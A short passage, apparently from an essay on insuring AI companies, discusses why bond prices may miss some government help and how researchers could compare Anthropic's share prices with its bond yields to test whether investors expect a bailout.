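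Bond prices would also not reflect some kinds of government help. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that the state could pay for emergency work to contain a disaster, or for relief to its victims, without rescuing the company responsible. The company would then avoid paying for part of the harm it caused, but its lenders might still lose everything, so they would have no reason to charge it lower interest.

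Testing whether investors expect a financial rescue is more practical now that Anthropic is on the stock market. Once its shares have traded long enough, researchers can use their prices to estimate how likely the company is to fail, then compare that estimate with the interest on any bonds it sells.
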